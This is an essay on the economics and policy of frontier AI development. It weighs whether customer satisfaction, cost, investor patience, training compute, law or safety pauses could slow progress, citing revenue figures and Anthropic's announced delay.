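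These two statements may be compatible. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. The remarks also came later and may refer to newer models. OpenAI falls between the two. Its progress in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, sped up sharply in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

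Anthropic's use of AI in its research shows that a model can be valuable before anyone buys it. Much of the acceleration that METR measured came from models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not yet released. In the earlier example, the developer fell $2 billion short when rivals caught up after six months. If the new model also saved $2 billion on research, the developer would break even.

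However, that saving is only useful if the developer wants to continue the research. A company can't justify each model indefinitely by saying that it will help build the next one. At some point it has to sell something, whether a stronger model, a cheaper one or a drug that its models helped to discover, although AI-assisted research can make it possible for a smaller group of buyers to pay for stronger models.

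### Governments

Governments may want stronger AI even if households and most companies don't, because they compare their systems with those of other countries. The researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* concludes that the implicit one is "the larger, the better". In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

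This kind of demand resembles a contest, so it needn't end at any particular level of capability. But a government may want to win and still decline to pay for it. The US government wanted a supersonic airliner, but Congress stopped funding the Boeing 2707. So far, investors and customers have paid most of the cost of frontier AI. If they withdrew, a government would have to decide whether a lead was worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

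### When the money could run out

Customer satisfaction is more likely to slow development if developers can charge extra for a better model only for a short time. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. If a lead lasts only a few months, even eager customers may not pay the higher price long enough to cover the cost of developing the model.

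Price competition can reduce the extra price a developer charges, as well as how long it can charge it. On 21 September xAI launched Grok 4.7, whose main selling point was its price. The next day OpenAI released cheaper versions of GPT-6, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 lost much of its price advantage within 24 hours of its launch. If competition limited our invented developer to charging its 1,000 companies 10% more instead of 50%, it would need 50 months to recover its $5 billion.

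Mills still thinks the price war is good for the AI industry as a whole, and cites a Citadel Securities report that found that total spending kept rising as tokens got cheaper. But Ramp's customers spent only 1.5% more over August and September combined. Even if total spending grows, developers may earn too little on each token to pay for research.

OpenAI is under financial strain. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year before, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned.

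It's impossible to tell from the loss alone whether OpenAI could profit by selling its present models without developing new ones. If it could, impatient investors might well push it to stop development. But they would gain less than they hoped, because the present models would soon have to compete with cheaper ones.

Two flat months at one company also don't show that customers in general are satisfied. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Some of the growth OpenAI missed may have gone to Anthropic. Revenue can't keep growing tenfold a year for long, though, and investors who paid for that growth may be disappointed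 long before customers lose interest.

Investors' patience depends on what they think later models could do. Someone who sees a 10% chance that a developer will eventually be worth $2 trillion should be willing to cover up to $200 billion of losses, even if nobody wants to pay more for the next model. If a few disappointing releases reduce that chance to 2%, the limit falls to $40 billion, which is less than a year of losses at OpenAI's recent rate. Funding could therefore shrink more suddenly than demand, because customers tend to lose interest in a product one at a time.

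Anthropic's securities filings describe plans to build further frontier models, with some delays, rather than rely on existing ones. The company disclosed in its 26 October filing that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic added that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based mostly on what it expected from future models.

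Anthropic's shares, which began trading on 19 November, rose by about 7% on 30 November, when the company announced that the delay would last at least six weeks. Some funds had to buy the stock that day because an index provider was adding it to its indexes. The rise therefore isn't good evidence that investors liked the delay, though it does suggest that they weren't alarmed.

### What if training takes less computing power?

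Most estimates of the cost of staying at the frontier start from the computing power needed to train a model. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) adds that public estimates have typically been too high, and credits most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

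Performing 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, assuming a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Leaked documents suggest OpenAI has been spending far more on training, roughly $10 billion. The two figures concern different companies, but much of a developer's training budget probably goes on experiments, failed attempts and other models rather than the final run of the model it sells. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

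Cheaper final training runs would make it easier for a small group of demanding customers to sustain the development of stronger models. A developer that had already paid for the research would then save little by not training the model. Halving the computation for its final runs would also delay its progress by less than five months (ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years) if algorithms get six times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. That assumes its research continues at the same speed, which it wouldn't if the developer also halved its experiments.

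Once rivals know how, they can also train a comparable model cheaply. A developer's advantage therefore depends on keeping its methods secret, and customers may pay a higher price only until rivals learn them. More companies would be able to build frontier models, but each might earn less from them.

Lower training costs also make progress harder to follow from outside. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The difference came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results. Somebody who judged progress by the size of training runs, or by orders for new chips, could mistake this change of method for a halt in development.

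### Slowdowns with other causes

Development could also slow down while customers still wanted better models. The signs would differ:

| Cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | Buyers turn down a better model even at about the old price |
| Cost | Buyers want a better model but won't pay enough to cover its development |
| Technical limits | Developers spend as much as before, but new models are hardly any better |
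| Law | Companies under the same law slow down together, and others don't |
| Safety pause | A company with money and willing customers delays its next model |

Anthropic describes a future, which it considers unlikely, in which progress stalls because more computing power and data can't produce better judgement, or because the world runs short of chips and electricity. A shortage would limit what companies could sell, as the memory shortage of 2026 did with phones, so lower sales would be weak evidence of what people wanted.

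Laws may not slow every developer equally. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as passed, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so some of the most capable models could fall below its limit. In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. For now, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using its own new frontier models this way.

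Anthropic's present delay looks like a safety pause, since its models were improving quickly and its sales had been growing fast. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't confirm how long the delay is. A company whose customers had lost interest in better models could also call its slowdown a safety pause. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether customers were still asking for better models and how much they had offered to pay.

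Developers could delay releases without slowing development. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American companies keep building stronger models but test them for an extra six months before release. Customers might assume that progress had stalled, even though the developers were already using the new models in their research. Chinese companies would also have fewer recent models to learn from, so they might not catch up during the delay.
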